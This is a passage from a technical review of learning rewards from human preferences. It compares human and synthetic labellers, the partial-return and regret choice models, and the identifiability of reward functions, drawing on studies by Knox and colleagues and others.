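In simulated driving, agents trained on the crowd's labels had a success rate of 71%, compared with 63% for those trained on synthetic labels. Crowd labels also led to higher average scores in all five Atari games tested, although the difference was large only in Breakout and Qbert. In Qbert, the agent trained on crowd labels scored 11,301 and the one trained on synthetic labels scored 8,171. Christiano and colleagues had blamed their failure in this game on short clips that were hard to judge. The new result shows that human labels can work for Qbert, but the setting was easier because the policy learned from recordings of fairly competent play.

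Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a slightly larger drop in performance with human labels. Across seven datasets, the average score fell from 78.6 with synthetic labels to 75.5 with human ones. Most of the drop came from one dataset of a simulated walker, where the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. Yuan and colleagues found almost no difference on the same kind of data (109.8 and 109.4), so the size of the drop doesn't depend on the task alone. The method of Luu and colleagues uses a few labelled pairs to guess the labels of thousands of others, which may multiply the effect of each wrong answer.

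The choice of labeller can also change which algorithm looks best. In *Preference Transformer* (2023), the researchers labelled the clips themselves and often disagreed with the synthetic labeller in every task. In one maze example, the human label took account of the robot's direction, unlike the synthetic one. Simple reward models did much worse with human labels than with synthetic ones, while a model that could use the whole clip did well with both. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports the opposite pattern for one combination of methods, which did much worse with synthetic labels. An algorithm's success with a synthetic labeller is therefore weak evidence that it will work with people.

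### Choices against a hand-written reward

The full counts behind the 60.7% agreement between the drone designer of Merk and colleagues and the hand-written reward show a little more about the mismatch:

| | Person chose first clip | Person chose second clip | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula favoured first clip | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Formula favoured second clip | 196 | 238 | 39 |

The disagreements were split fairly evenly (167 and 196), so favouring one side of the screen can explain little of the disagreement. With ties included, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is 0.21, compared with about 0 for guessing.

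The figure would probably have been higher for randomly chosen pairs. After the first round, the program selected many pairs on which its reward models disagreed, and such pairs tend to be hard to judge. Metcalf and colleagues selected pairs in a similar way, so neither study shows how often people's choices would match a formula across behaviour in general.

Despite the low agreement, the policy trained on the designer's choices flew continuous loops in simulation and then, with no further training, on a real 220-gram drone. The designer also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight, for which no reward function existed. These results show that the choices contained enough information to learn the manoeuvres, but not that they were better than the formula. Policies trained on the formula, or on synthetic labels derived from it, also flew the loops on the real drone, and the designer picked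 which version of the policy trained on human choices to fly.

Other recent studies have found the same kind of disagreement but measured it less fully. Cao and colleagues asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window, and displayed each clip's return above it as a reference for unclear cases. In comparisons like the one shown in the paper, most volunteers still chose the clip with the lower return, apparently because the other looked clumsy or indirect. Cao and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and displaying the returns would have inflated any measure of how often choices agreed with them.

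People's choices don't always match even their own scores. In *RoboArena* (2025), a scheme for testing robots at many sites, evaluators watched two policies attempt the same task, gave each a rough score for how much of the task it completed, and said which they preferred. In 11% of the comparisons, the preference didn't match the scores. Preferences also reflected how the robot did the task. Some evaluators scored the two attempts equally but preferred the one in which the robot moved more decisively or relied less on luck.

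### Agreement between people, and with oneself

Agreement between people varies a great deal with what they are comparing. *R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) had three people compare 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings, to rank policies rather than to learn a reward. All three agreed on 78.5% of the pairs in one setting and 80% in the other. If the remaining pairs split two to one and "left" and "right" were equally common, kappa would be just over 0.7, well above any value for the walker crowd. The policies ranged from almost never succeeding to succeeding about two times in three, so many of the pairs were probably easy.

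Instructions and filtering can raise agreement too. Yuan and colleagues showed crowd workers five worked examples and removed labels that failed an accuracy check. They report that the remaining labels matched expert labels 98% of the time for a left turn in simulated driving. The check compared workers with experts, so part of the 98% comes from selection. The figure also measures agreement with the researchers' judgement, not with a reward function.

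Disagreement between labellers may cause problems that don't appear in tests with a synthetic labeller. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used the crowd labels of Yuan and colleagues to test a method for choosing informative pairs. In two tasks, the method did far worse than choosing pairs at random. The paper suggests this happened because different labellers wanted different things, but it didn't test that explanation.

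Very few researchers have measured self-consistency by showing a person the same pair of trajectories twice. Metcalf and colleagues' platform did not let anyone judge the same pair more than once, and Merk and colleagues report no repeated pairs.

The clearest figures on consistency come from *FARPLS* (2024), which tested a labelling tool for robot videos. Forty-two people each compared 105 pairs of clips of a robot arm moving cans, and saw ten of those pairs again at intervals during the session. The group using an ordinary two-video display gave the same answer 79% of the time, compared with 89% for the group using the new tool, which highlights key moments and reminds people to concentrate. All the repeats came within a single session, so consistency over days or weeks could be lower.

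Studies in which people score behaviours instead of choosing between them give mixed results on how consistent the scores are. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people each scored 200 robot scenes twice and were highly consistent on one question and somewhat less so on another. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) repeated five questions and excluded eight raters whose answers varied too much. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people who scored an agent in real time gave very different scores to nearly identical stretches of behaviour.

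Self-consistency limits how well any reward function can predict a person's choices. If there are only two possible answers and someone repeats theirs 79% of the time, even a function that always predicted their usual answer would be right between 79% and 88% of the time, depending on how much the pairs vary in difficulty.

By the same reasoning, if the drone formula always favoured the clip that its designer would usually choose, so that every disagreement was a slip, the designer would have repeated an answer at most 61% of the time. People comparing the robot arm clips were much more consistent, but the designer was judging 1.25-second clips of fast flight. About a hundred repeated pairs would have been enough to tell whether the designer's consistency was closer to 61% or to 79%, and so whether slips alone could explain the mismatch.

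## Do people judge the outcome of a behaviour or the quality of its decisions?

A labeller whose choices contradict a reference reward may still want what that reward describes, but compare clips by a different rule from the one the algorithm assumes. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, and argue that labellers consider where the behaviour leads as well as the reward collected within the clip.

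One of their examples is a car moving at high speed near a brick wall. In one clip, the car is about to crash but hasn't yet, so it has lost no reward. In the other, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape and loses a little reward. The first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second. The same problem arises in games like chess, where the reward comes at the end, so partial return can't distinguish a brilliant mid-game move from a blunder.

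### From partial return to regret

Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of state $s$ under the best possible policy. If every action has a predictable result, the regret of a single step is the value that the step throws away:

$$V^*(s_t) - \left[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\right]$$

The bracket contains the reward for the step plus the value of the state it leads to. For the best possible action this equals $V^*(s_t)$, so the regret is zero. For any other action it is smaller, so the regret is positive. When we add up the steps of a segment, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last values remain:

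$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left(R + V^*(s_n)\right)$$

Here $R$ is the partial return, $s_0$ is the state at the start of the segment and $s_n$ is the state at its end. The preference model puts regret into the same logistic curve as before, with the order reversed because less regret is better:

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{regret}_2-\text{regret}_1)}}$$

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal, and two clips both start five moves away from it:

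| | Two moves towards the goal | Two moves straight away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Start value | −5 | −5 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| End value | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The partial return model predicts that people will choose the first clip 50% of the time. The regret model predicts about 98%.

The two models make the same predictions if both clips start in the same state and run until the task ends, because the start values cancel and no reward remains to be earned afterwards. The choice of model therefore matters most for short clips cut from the middle of a task, which labellers usually see.

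### The delivery experiment

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers taught subjects the van-driving game described earlier, presented its rewards as dollars gained or lost, and told them to maximise the van's financial outcome. After driving on practice maps and twice on the 10-by-10 map used in the test, each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move routes. Subjects could also answer "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers left the "can't tell" answers out of the analysis.

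Of the 143 subjects, 58 scored too low on a comprehension quiz, and another 35 at least once chose a route that hit a sheep over one that didn't. Knox and colleagues discarded the data from both groups. The remaining 50 subjects made 1,812 choices about 1,245 different pairs.

To see how well each model predicts these choices, Knox and colleagues used the taught reward, fitted only its scale, and measured the cross-entropy loss on choices held out of the fitting. The last column of this table converts each loss into the constant probability for the observed answers that would give the same loss:

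| Choice rule | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts the choices better than partial return, but neither predicts individual choices well, partly because many of the pairs were probably hard to choose between. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, didn't improve any of the models.

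The rule in the last row is the most informative about what people were doing. It scores a segment by a weighted sum of its start value, its partial return and its end value, and learns the weights from the choices. Scaled so that the largest weight is 1, they compare with the two simpler rules as follows:

| | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
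| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1 | 0.94 |

People gave the value of the van's end position almost as much weight as it has in the regret model, but they gave the value of its start position only about half its weight in the model. The start value corrects for unequal starting positions. Without it, a van that starts next to its destination and wastes time can score higher than one that starts far away and drives perfectly. People applied only about half of this correction, which suggests that they judged partly how well the van was driven and partly the outcome.

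A simpler test, which doesn't rely on a logistic curve, leads to a similar conclusion. Knox and colleagues took pairs with the same difference in partial return and checked whether people's choices still depended on how much each route had improved the van's position. They did this for differences of −1 and −2, the only ones with enough informative pairs. The rank correlation was at least 0.3 in both cases (p < 0.0001). If people had cared only about partial return, the correlation would have been close to zero.

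This is good evidence that subjects looked beyond the rewards in the clip. However, several features of the experiment probably made the effect larger than it would be elsewhere:

- Knox and colleagues deliberately chose many pairs on which the two models disagree. This is a sensible way to compare the models, but on ordinary pairs the difference in fit would probably be smaller.
- The instructions told subjects to maximise the outcome of the whole delivery, and the map showed them where the destination was. Someone watching a second of a drone's flight has much less to go on.
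- The routes were only three moves long, so most of what mattered to the delivery usually lay outside them.

The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. In the delivery game, bad moves were easy to spot, but Knox and colleagues designed the maps so that the best move was hard to work out from most positions. The model still predicted choices better than partial return did, so it can be useful even when people judge imperfectly. But the game was one small grid world, and people were taught its reward. The assumption could fail much more badly in a task where labellers have little idea what good play looks like.

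### Does the better-fitting rule produce better rewards?

The purpose of predicting choices is to learn a reward function, and the regret model's main benefit there was that it needed fewer choices. Knox and colleagues divided the 1,812 choices into training sets of different sizes and learned a reward function from each set under each model. With about 18 to 91 choices per set, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 181 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, and the regret model's average return was only slightly higher in most cases.

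Another test applied the learned rewards to 100 new maps with the same underlying reward function. The regret and partial return models did about equally well at four of the seven training-set sizes, and the regret model did better at the other three. At two of those three sizes, the partial return model failed to produce near-optimal driving about twice as often as the regret model.

One much more dramatic result is weak evidence of how people choose, because it comes from a weakness in the partial return model that would remain even if people followed the model perfectly. Knox and colleagues collected the choices in two rounds. With only the 1,437 choices from the first round, partial return gave a normalised return of −12.7, far worse than driving at random, while regret gave 0.999. In those pairs, both routes contained the same number of moves before the delivery ended, so under partial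 return the choices couldn't show whether a move costs money or earns it. If the algorithm concludes that moves earn money, the van does best by never arriving. The second round fixed the problem by adding pairs in which the routes ended at different times, and removing those pairs brought the score back to −12.7.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) may explain why partial return otherwise does so well even if people don't follow it. The paper examines what an algorithm learns when people choose by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm learns each step's optimal advantage, which is the regret with its sign reversed, and treats it as a reward. In the example above, a move towards the goal would get 0 and a move away from it −2. An agent that maximises these rewards still heads for the goal, because the best decisions always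 get zero and all others get less.

The agent can therefore behave correctly even though the reward is wrong. These numbers reflect which decisions are good on a particular map, not what the person values, so if the goal moved, they would still lead the agent to the old location.

The regret model also has drawbacks. To calculate regret, the algorithm needs to know the best possible behaviour under every reward function it considers during learning. Knox and colleagues approximated that behaviour with a collection of policies trained on 70 randomly generated reward functions. Learning was slower than with partial return, and the training loss was unstable. They consider scaling the method to complex tasks an open problem.

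In tests with synthetic labellers, wrongly assuming that they chose by regret also gave worse results than wrongly assuming that they chose by partial return. Knox and colleagues don't find this worrying, since people don't seem to choose by partial return. But the fitted weights show that people don't follow the regret model exactly either.

Knox and colleagues also learned rewards with the three-weight rule and with a rule that ignores the start value. The regret model did at least as well as both at every training-set size, even though the three-weight rule predicted people's choices better, so the model that best predicts choices isn't always the best one for learning rewards.

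### Good decisions and good luck

In the delivery game every move had a predictable result, so a good decision always led to a good outcome. Chance can separate the two. The general formula for the regret of a step is

$$V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$$

where $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a_t$ and then behaves optimally. This judges the action by its average result, whatever actually happened. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues contrast it with the change in expected return, which judges what actually happened:

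$$\text{change in expected return} = R + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

If results are predictable, this is regret with the sign reversed, as the earlier formula shows. We therefore can't use the delivery data to tell the two rules apart.

A lottery ticket makes the difference clear. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and has a 1% chance of winning $100. Buying it loses $1 on average, so the best decision is not to buy. A clip shows the purchase and the draw but ends before the prize is paid:

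| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ticket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winning ticket | −2 | 98 | 1 |
| Losing ticket | −2 | −2 | 1 |

A labeller who follows partial return chooses the winning ticket over no ticket 12% of the time, because the clip shows only the ticket's cost. One who follows the change in expected return chooses it almost every time. One who follows regret chooses it 27% of the time, as often as a losing ticket, because buying the ticket was an equally bad decision in both cases.

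An algorithm that assumes people judge by regret treats a preference for the winning ticket as approval of the decision to buy it. If the clips contain unusually many winners, the robot will learn to gamble.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example from the delivery game in which a van enters a tunnel and comes out at a random exit. One of the exits has a sheep on it. A van that takes the tunnel and gets lucky can have a better outcome than one that avoids it, even though avoiding it was the better decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either the outcome or the decision, and that training and the wording of the question affect which they use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later tested this idea.

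Knox and colleagues compared the models in tasks with random results, but only with synthetic labellers. In these tasks, entering certain cells led to a large gain or a large loss with equal probability. The regret model learned near-optimal behaviour in every task when trained on labels that followed regret. The partial return model, trained on labels that followed partial return, failed in all ten tasks where the possible gain was 1,000 and the possible loss 50. These results show what an algorithm could learn if people judged decisions rather than luck, but they provide no evidence that people do so.

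### What does the labeller expect to happen next?

Regret and the change in expected return both assume that labellers know how valuable a situation would be if the agent behaved perfectly from then on. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, drop this assumption. Their rule scores a segment by its bootstrapped return:

$$R + V(s_n)$$

$V(s_n)$ is the future reward that the labeller expects after the clip. The labeller may be wrong about this reward and need not assume optimal behaviour. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same rule.

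Marklund and Van Roy give an example in which an algorithm learns the wrong reward because it ignores these expectations. One action earns 0 and leads to a state that the labeller values at 1. Another earns 0.5 and leads to a state the labeller values at −1. Adding the reward and the state's value gives scores of 1 and −0.5, so the labeller chooses the first action 82% of the time. An algorithm that assumes partial return will infer that the first action earns more, when it earns less. If the labeller saw the same actions lead to other states, the algorithm could learn the opposite, so the learned reward depends on which pairs the labeller saw.

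This argument is theoretical, but the delivery experiment offers some indirect support for it. People gave the end of a route nearly as much weight as the rewards along it. But they also gave some weight to the start, which isn't part of the bootstrapped return. The analysis also used the true value of each position under perfect driving, not the value subjects believed it had.

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, object to a different part of the regret model. Its formula credits each step with the best possible continuation, even if the policy that produced the clip would have gone on to fail. They instead measure regret against what that policy would achieve.

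The two methods can make very different predictions. For example, two one-move clips might both start five moves from the goal in the earlier task, where the agent loses 1 point per move. In the first clip, the agent moves towards the goal, but under its policy it would then wander for ten more moves before arriving. In the second, the agent moves away, but under its policy it would then go straight to the goal in six moves. The model of Knox and colleagues gives the clips regrets of 0 and 2, so it predicts that people will choose the first clip 88% of the time. Cho and colleagues' method, ignoring its bonus for varied actions, gives regrets of 6 and 2, so it predicts that people will choose the first clip only 2% of the time.

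A labeller who sees only these two moves cannot know what either policy will do next. The rule is more plausible if labellers have watched the policies for a while, or if the clips are long enough to show how competent the policies are.

Cho and colleagues tested their method on simulated robot-arm tasks, using recordings from policies of mixed quality. With one comparison per segment, it learned to pick objects from a bin with an 84% success rate, compared with 18% for a similar method that assumes an optimal continuation. An ordinary reward-learning method reached 48% on this task but did better than Cho's method at opening a door (44% against 34%). The labels came from a program already trained to do each task well, which compared segments by their estimated regret. The results show that information about the policy can help an algorithm learn, but not that people take it into account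 when they choose.

Assmus and colleagues make a similar assumption in SP3O, their method for learning from choices without a reward model. They point out that people may not know the best way to do a task, especially a complicated one, but can often guess how the behaviour they see will continue. They assume that people judge a clip by the reward within it plus a rough estimate of how well the current policy will do afterwards. A labeller who judges this way will prefer a robot approaching its goal to one moving away, even if both are the same distance from the goal on average.

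How much this guess about the future matters depends on the length of the clip. Most of their experiments weight each step 1% less than the one before, so the guess has 96% of its full weight in a clip of five steps and 61% in a clip of fifty. Longer clips make labellers' mistakes about the future less harmful, but a labeller can judge fewer of them in the same time. In a simulated running task, the best clip length increased with the total amount of behaviour the labeller could watch.

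The labeller in these experiments was a program that used the reward the robot actually went on to collect, rather than a guess. In a second set of experiments, another program compared sentences by how toxic they were. Assmus and colleagues have therefore shown that the method can work when the forecasts are good, but they haven't tested whether people can make such forecasts from a short clip.

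## Could error-free choices still point to the wrong reward?

Even if researchers knew which rule people follow, the choices might not contain enough information to recover a suitable reward function. Suppose a labeller sees the full state in every clip (hidden states add further ambiguity), follows the preference model perfectly and answers every possible question any number of times. Two reward functions with different best policies may still produce the same choices, in which case no algorithm can tell from them which one the labeller has.

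Knox and colleagues define the property that rules this out. Take a labeller with reward function $r$ and discount factor $\gamma$ who follows the preference model, and collect infinitely many answers about every possible pair of segments of a given length. The preference model is identifiable if every reward function $\hat r$ and discount factor $\hat\gamma$ that fit these answers best have the same set of optimal policies, $\Pi^*$, as the labeller's own:

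$$\Pi^*(\hat r,\hat\gamma)=\Pi^*(r,\gamma)$$

This must hold for every segment length and every reward function the labeller might have. The definition requires only that the learned reward lead to the right behaviour, so a reward twice as large as the true one would pass. It concerns only the information in the choices, which a particular algorithm may still fail to extract.

### A gamble with an unknown prize

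Under the usual partial return model, error-free choices can fail to identify the right reward. Knox and colleagues show this with a single decision between a safe action that earns 0 and a risky action that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the win were worth only 9, the average would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. In both cases, a labeller who always picks the higher total reward prefers the win to the safe action and the safe action to the loss, so these choices can't show which action is better.

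The labeller compares one-step clips, each showing an action and its result:

| | Win worth 11 | Win worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | Gamble | Safe |
| Order by partial return | Win, safe, loss | Win, safe, loss |
| Order by regret | Win and loss tied, then safe | Safe, then win and loss tied |

A labeller who follows partial return makes the same choices in both cases. Even after seeing all of those choices, an algorithm could infer a reward of 9 when the true reward is 11, and would then teach the agent to avoid a gamble it should take. The choices show which outcomes are better but not by how much, and the value of the gamble depends on the size of the difference. Judging by the change in expected return doesn't help, because it ranks the three clips in the same order as partial return. A labeller who follows regret judges the action by its average result, so their ranking of the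 clips changes when the best action does.

The same failure can occur without any chance events. Suppose an agent can quit for a reward of −10 or finish a task in two moves with equal rewards. If each move gives −4, finishing gives −8 in total and is better than quitting. If each gives −6, finishing gives −12 and is worse. A labeller who compares single moves prefers moving to quitting in both cases, so the choices are the same. Clips of two moves would distinguish the two cases, but Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar task for any fixed clip length.

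In simulations with a synthetic labeller that made no errors, the partial return model learned good behaviour more often as clips grew from one move to 20. At 20 moves, it did about as well as the regret model.

### What clips of equal length leave out

Partial return has another problem even if labellers' errors match the model exactly. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect choices between segments of equal length, but it can change the best policy.

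In the earlier task, an agent loses 1 point per move until it reaches a goal. Two unfinished clips of three moves both have a partial return of −3, so the labeller picks each one half the time. If we add 2 to the reward for every move, both clips have a partial return of 3, and the labeller still picks each one half the time. But the agent now earns 1 point per move, so its best policy is never to reach the goal. This reversal requires episodes that vary in length. If every episode lasts exactly 100 steps, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return, and the best policy doesn't change.

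This is what went wrong in the delivery experiment before the researchers added pairs of routes that ended at different times. Those pairs helped because Knox and colleagues set the reward to zero after an episode ends. Suppose one three-move clip wanders throughout, and the other reaches the goal on its first move and then stands still. With the true reward, their partial returns are −3 and −1, so the labeller chooses the early finish 88% of the time. If each move earned 1 point, the partial returns would be 3 and 1, and the labeller would choose the early finish only 12% of the time, so the choices now distinguish the two reward functions.

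However, this repair assumes that people also treat the time after the end as worth nothing, and Knox and colleagues doubt that they always do. A labeller might give a robot extra credit for finishing early because it could then start another job, and the algorithm would wrongly infer from that credit a penalty for moving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also added pairs of this kind to their human data, but a program labelled them using the true reward, which isn't available outside an experiment.

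Other researchers have dealt with the constant by normalising the learned reward, limiting its range or penalising large values. Many also force every episode to last equally long. Each of these makes the learning problem well defined, but the agent's incentive to finish then depends on the designer's choice of method rather than the labeller's answers. Knox and colleagues advise researchers who force a fixed length to explain the bias this introduces.

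Choices between one-step clips also don't reveal the discount factor. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now and stop, or earn nothing now and 2 points on the next move. Waiting is worth 1.8 points with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes it the better option, but only 0.8 with a factor of 0.4, which makes it the worse one. A labeller who judges single steps by their reward prefers 2 points to 1 and 1 to none, whatever the discount factor is.

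This matters for chatbots, where a segment is usually a single reply. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* points out that developers usually train the chatbot to maximise the score of each reply separately. This amounts to a discount factor of zero, even though a conversation has many turns.

### Information in the errors

We can use a labeller's errors to estimate the size of reward gaps, which error-free choices leave unknown. In the gamble, the risky action is better if the win is further above zero than the loss is below it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make fewer errors when the gap is wider. We can therefore compare how often a labeller wrongly picks the safe clip over the win with how often they wrongly pick the loss over the safe clip. If the first error is rarer, the win is further from zero than the loss, so the agent should gamble.

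Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved a general version of this. If labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model on partial returns, unlimited comparisons determine the reward for every step that can occur. The problem with the constant doesn't arise here because their result allows comparisons between clips of different lengths, even between a single step and an empty clip. It also assumes the discount factor and temperature are known. If labellers make no errors, their choices reveal only the order of the partial returns. In some tasks that order determines everything about the reward except its scale, but in others it allows any change that keeps the rewards in the same order and leaves zero at zero.

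In practice, this information may be very hard to extract. With the rewards in the example, a labeller wrongly prefers the safe clip to a win of 11 about once in 60,000 answers and to a win of 9 about once in 8,000, and makes the corresponding error with the loss once in 22,000. Pressing the wrong key once in a thousand answers would hide these differences. If the rewards were a tenth as large, the three rates would be 25%, 29% and 27%, but telling them apart reliably would still take thousands of answers per pair.

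In Knox and colleagues' simulations, noisy labels helped the partial return model in some tasks but not in others. In ten tasks where a gamble won 100 or lost 1,000, the model always failed with error-free labels and always succeeded with noisy ones. In the ten tasks mentioned earlier, where the gamble won 1,000 or lost 50, it failed with both kinds of label. The safe option in those tasks was worth 50, so the gamble was worth taking only if the win exceeded 150. The safe option was 100 points better than the loss and 950 points worse than the win. A labeller practically never errs on gaps that wide, so there were too few errors to infer the size of the win from.

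Researchers also have no independent way to check that errors follow the assumed curve. *Time will tell* (2018), an economics paper, notes that nobody can observe the distribution of the noise in people's judgements, so inferring the size of preferences from that noise takes strong assumptions or extra data such as response times. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that different rewards can produce the same choices. If a labeller chooses one option 73% of the time, the gap in reward may be 1, or 2 with the labeller paying half as much attention. The two options may even be equally good, with the labeller choosing the first by default. A larger model or more answers of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations.

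When everyone agrees on a choice, there are no errors to learn from. In a text example from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), nearly everyone prefers an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important.

Asking people about the gamble itself avoids relying on errors. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices between lotteries (sets of possible behaviours with known probabilities) determine the reward closely enough to find the best policy. In the example, a labeller would choose between the safe result and an equal chance of winning or losing, and the answer would directly show which action is better. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw (2021) studied learning from people's own decisions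 instead of their comparisons, and similarly found that preferences are easier to identify when the decisions involve more uncertainty.

### Why regret passes the test

Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable with or without errors. The argument is short:

1. With unlimited answers, the best-fitting reward function reproduces every choice probability, so it ranks all segments by regret in the same order as the labeller's own reward function does.
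2. Regret can't fall below zero, and it equals zero only if every action in the segment is optimal. The segments at the top of the ranking are therefore exactly the optimal ones.
3. Since the data include every possible segment, these top segments contain every optimal action in every state. The two reward functions therefore have the same optimal policies.

The second step fails for partial return, because a segment can have the highest sum of rewards through a lucky gamble rather than good decisions. The proof works without the logistic curve, as long as labellers choose the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal.

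The other conditions are demanding. The labeller has to judge by regret, and the delivery experiment only partly supports the idea that people do. Assmus and colleagues add that judging by regret requires the labeller to understand how the environment responds to actions, as well as knowing what they want. The algorithm must be able to represent any reward function and calculate regret exactly, and the data must cover every pair of segments. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that under the Bradley–Terry model, if people only compare items within separate groups, their choices don't show how items in different groups compare.

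With limited data, the regret model outperformed the partial return model, but by less than the theory might suggest. Knox and colleagues generated 100 delivery tasks and trained each model on choices from a synthetic labeller that followed that model. With 30 comparisons, the regret model learned near-optimal behaviour in 83 tasks and the partial return model in 73. With 3,000 comparisons, they did so in 96 and 91 tasks. These datasets included clips that ended early, which fixed the partial return model's most serious problem.

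Identifiability also guarantees good behaviour only in the environment where the labeller made the choices. Suppose the gamble wins 1 or loses nothing, instead of winning 11 or losing 10. The average is still 0.5, so every regret is the same and a labeller who judges by regret makes the same choices. If the chance of winning drops from 50% to 30%, the first gamble is worth 0.3 on average and the second −3.7, so the best action differs. Skalse and colleagues prove that data that depend only on the expected value of each action can't guarantee that the learned reward will still lead to good behaviour if the probabilities of different results change. Choices by partial return, with the right kind of errors, would distinguish these two gambles.

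### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most algorithms assume that people choose by partial return, but people may choose by something closer to regret. If they do, the algorithm learns each action's optimal advantage (its regret with the sign reversed) and uses it as a reward, as the previous section explained. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines when this does harm.

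If the algorithm learns the advantage perfectly, the agent still behaves optimally, because the best action in every state earns 0 and all others earn less. This holds for any discount factor, because the best possible future return is always 0.

These values also make good training signals because they show immediately whether an action was right. In 100 simulated tasks, a standard learning algorithm found good behaviour faster with the learned advantage than with the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest all this may explain why the partial return model still produced good rewards from the choices of people they had trained to judge by regret.

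The harm comes from learning errors, particularly errors in the same undetermined constant. In the task with the goal, a move towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a move away has an advantage of −2. If the learned values are 1.5 too high, they become 1.5 and −0.5. Stepping back and forth then earns 1 point per round trip, so the agent can collect points for ever without reaching the goal. Taking the action with the highest learned value in each state would still work, because adding a constant doesn't change which action that is.

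The paper predicts the effect from loops, which are sequences of moves that return to the same state. If the learned values around any loop add up to a positive number, the agent will avoid ending the episode. If the total is negative for every loop, the agent will try to end it. Either bias can help or hurt, depending on whether the best policy ends the episode. Using the learned values as a reward performed differently from taking the highest-valued action in 75 of 1,080 runs in small grid worlds. The prediction was correct in 73 of these, and both methods were nearly optimal in the other two. A program that judged by regret produced all the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how often the problem occurs with people.

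Including steps after the end of an episode, with their reward fixed at zero, brings the highest value in each state closer to 0 but not all the way. Subtracting that highest value from the value of every action in the state completely removes the bias towards or against finishing the episode. The paper advises against this subtraction because it may change the best policy if labellers actually judge by partial return. It also warns that its results don't make partial return a safe assumption, because the bias often remains.

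### Acting on an ambiguous answer

When several reward functions fit the choices, most algorithms pick one arbitrarily and train on it as though it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set of candidates, which they call the feasible set. For each possible decision, they calculate the largest loss that any candidate reward function would imply, and then choose the decision for which this loss is smallest:

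$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x}\ \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} L(r,x)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the feasible set, and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from decision $x$ if $r$ is the true reward function. The worst-case loss of the chosen decision measures how much the ambiguity matters for the task. If it is small, the feedback is good enough even if the reward functions in $\mathcal{R}$ look very different. Otherwise, people need to provide more feedback.

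In a demonstration of the algorithm Rob-ReL, a simulated person called Alice prefers one driving policy to another by 0.39 points of expected reward. Rob-ReL receives six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations, comparisons of trajectories and comparisons of policies. Under the reward functions consistent with this feedback, the difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. An estimate from an arbitrary one of these reward functions could be wrong by as much as 1.64. However, the range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't establish which policy Alice prefers.

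The gamble shows the limits of this approach for choosing actions. Suppose the algorithm knows from error-free choices only that the win and the loss are each worth between 0 and 20 points. Always gambling could lose an average of 10 points per decision, if the win is worth nothing and the loss is 20. Always playing safe could forgo just as much. Flipping a coin to decide whether to gamble reduces the worst case to an average of 5 points per decision, but asking the labeller another question would be better.

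Rob-ReL estimates how much better one policy is than another, but doesn't search for the best policy. It also treats each comparison as a hard constraint, so a single wrong answer could exclude the true reward function from the set. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies the same worst-case criterion to policies. It measures how much worse a policy does than the best policy for each candidate task, where the tasks may differ in their rewards, and looks for the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

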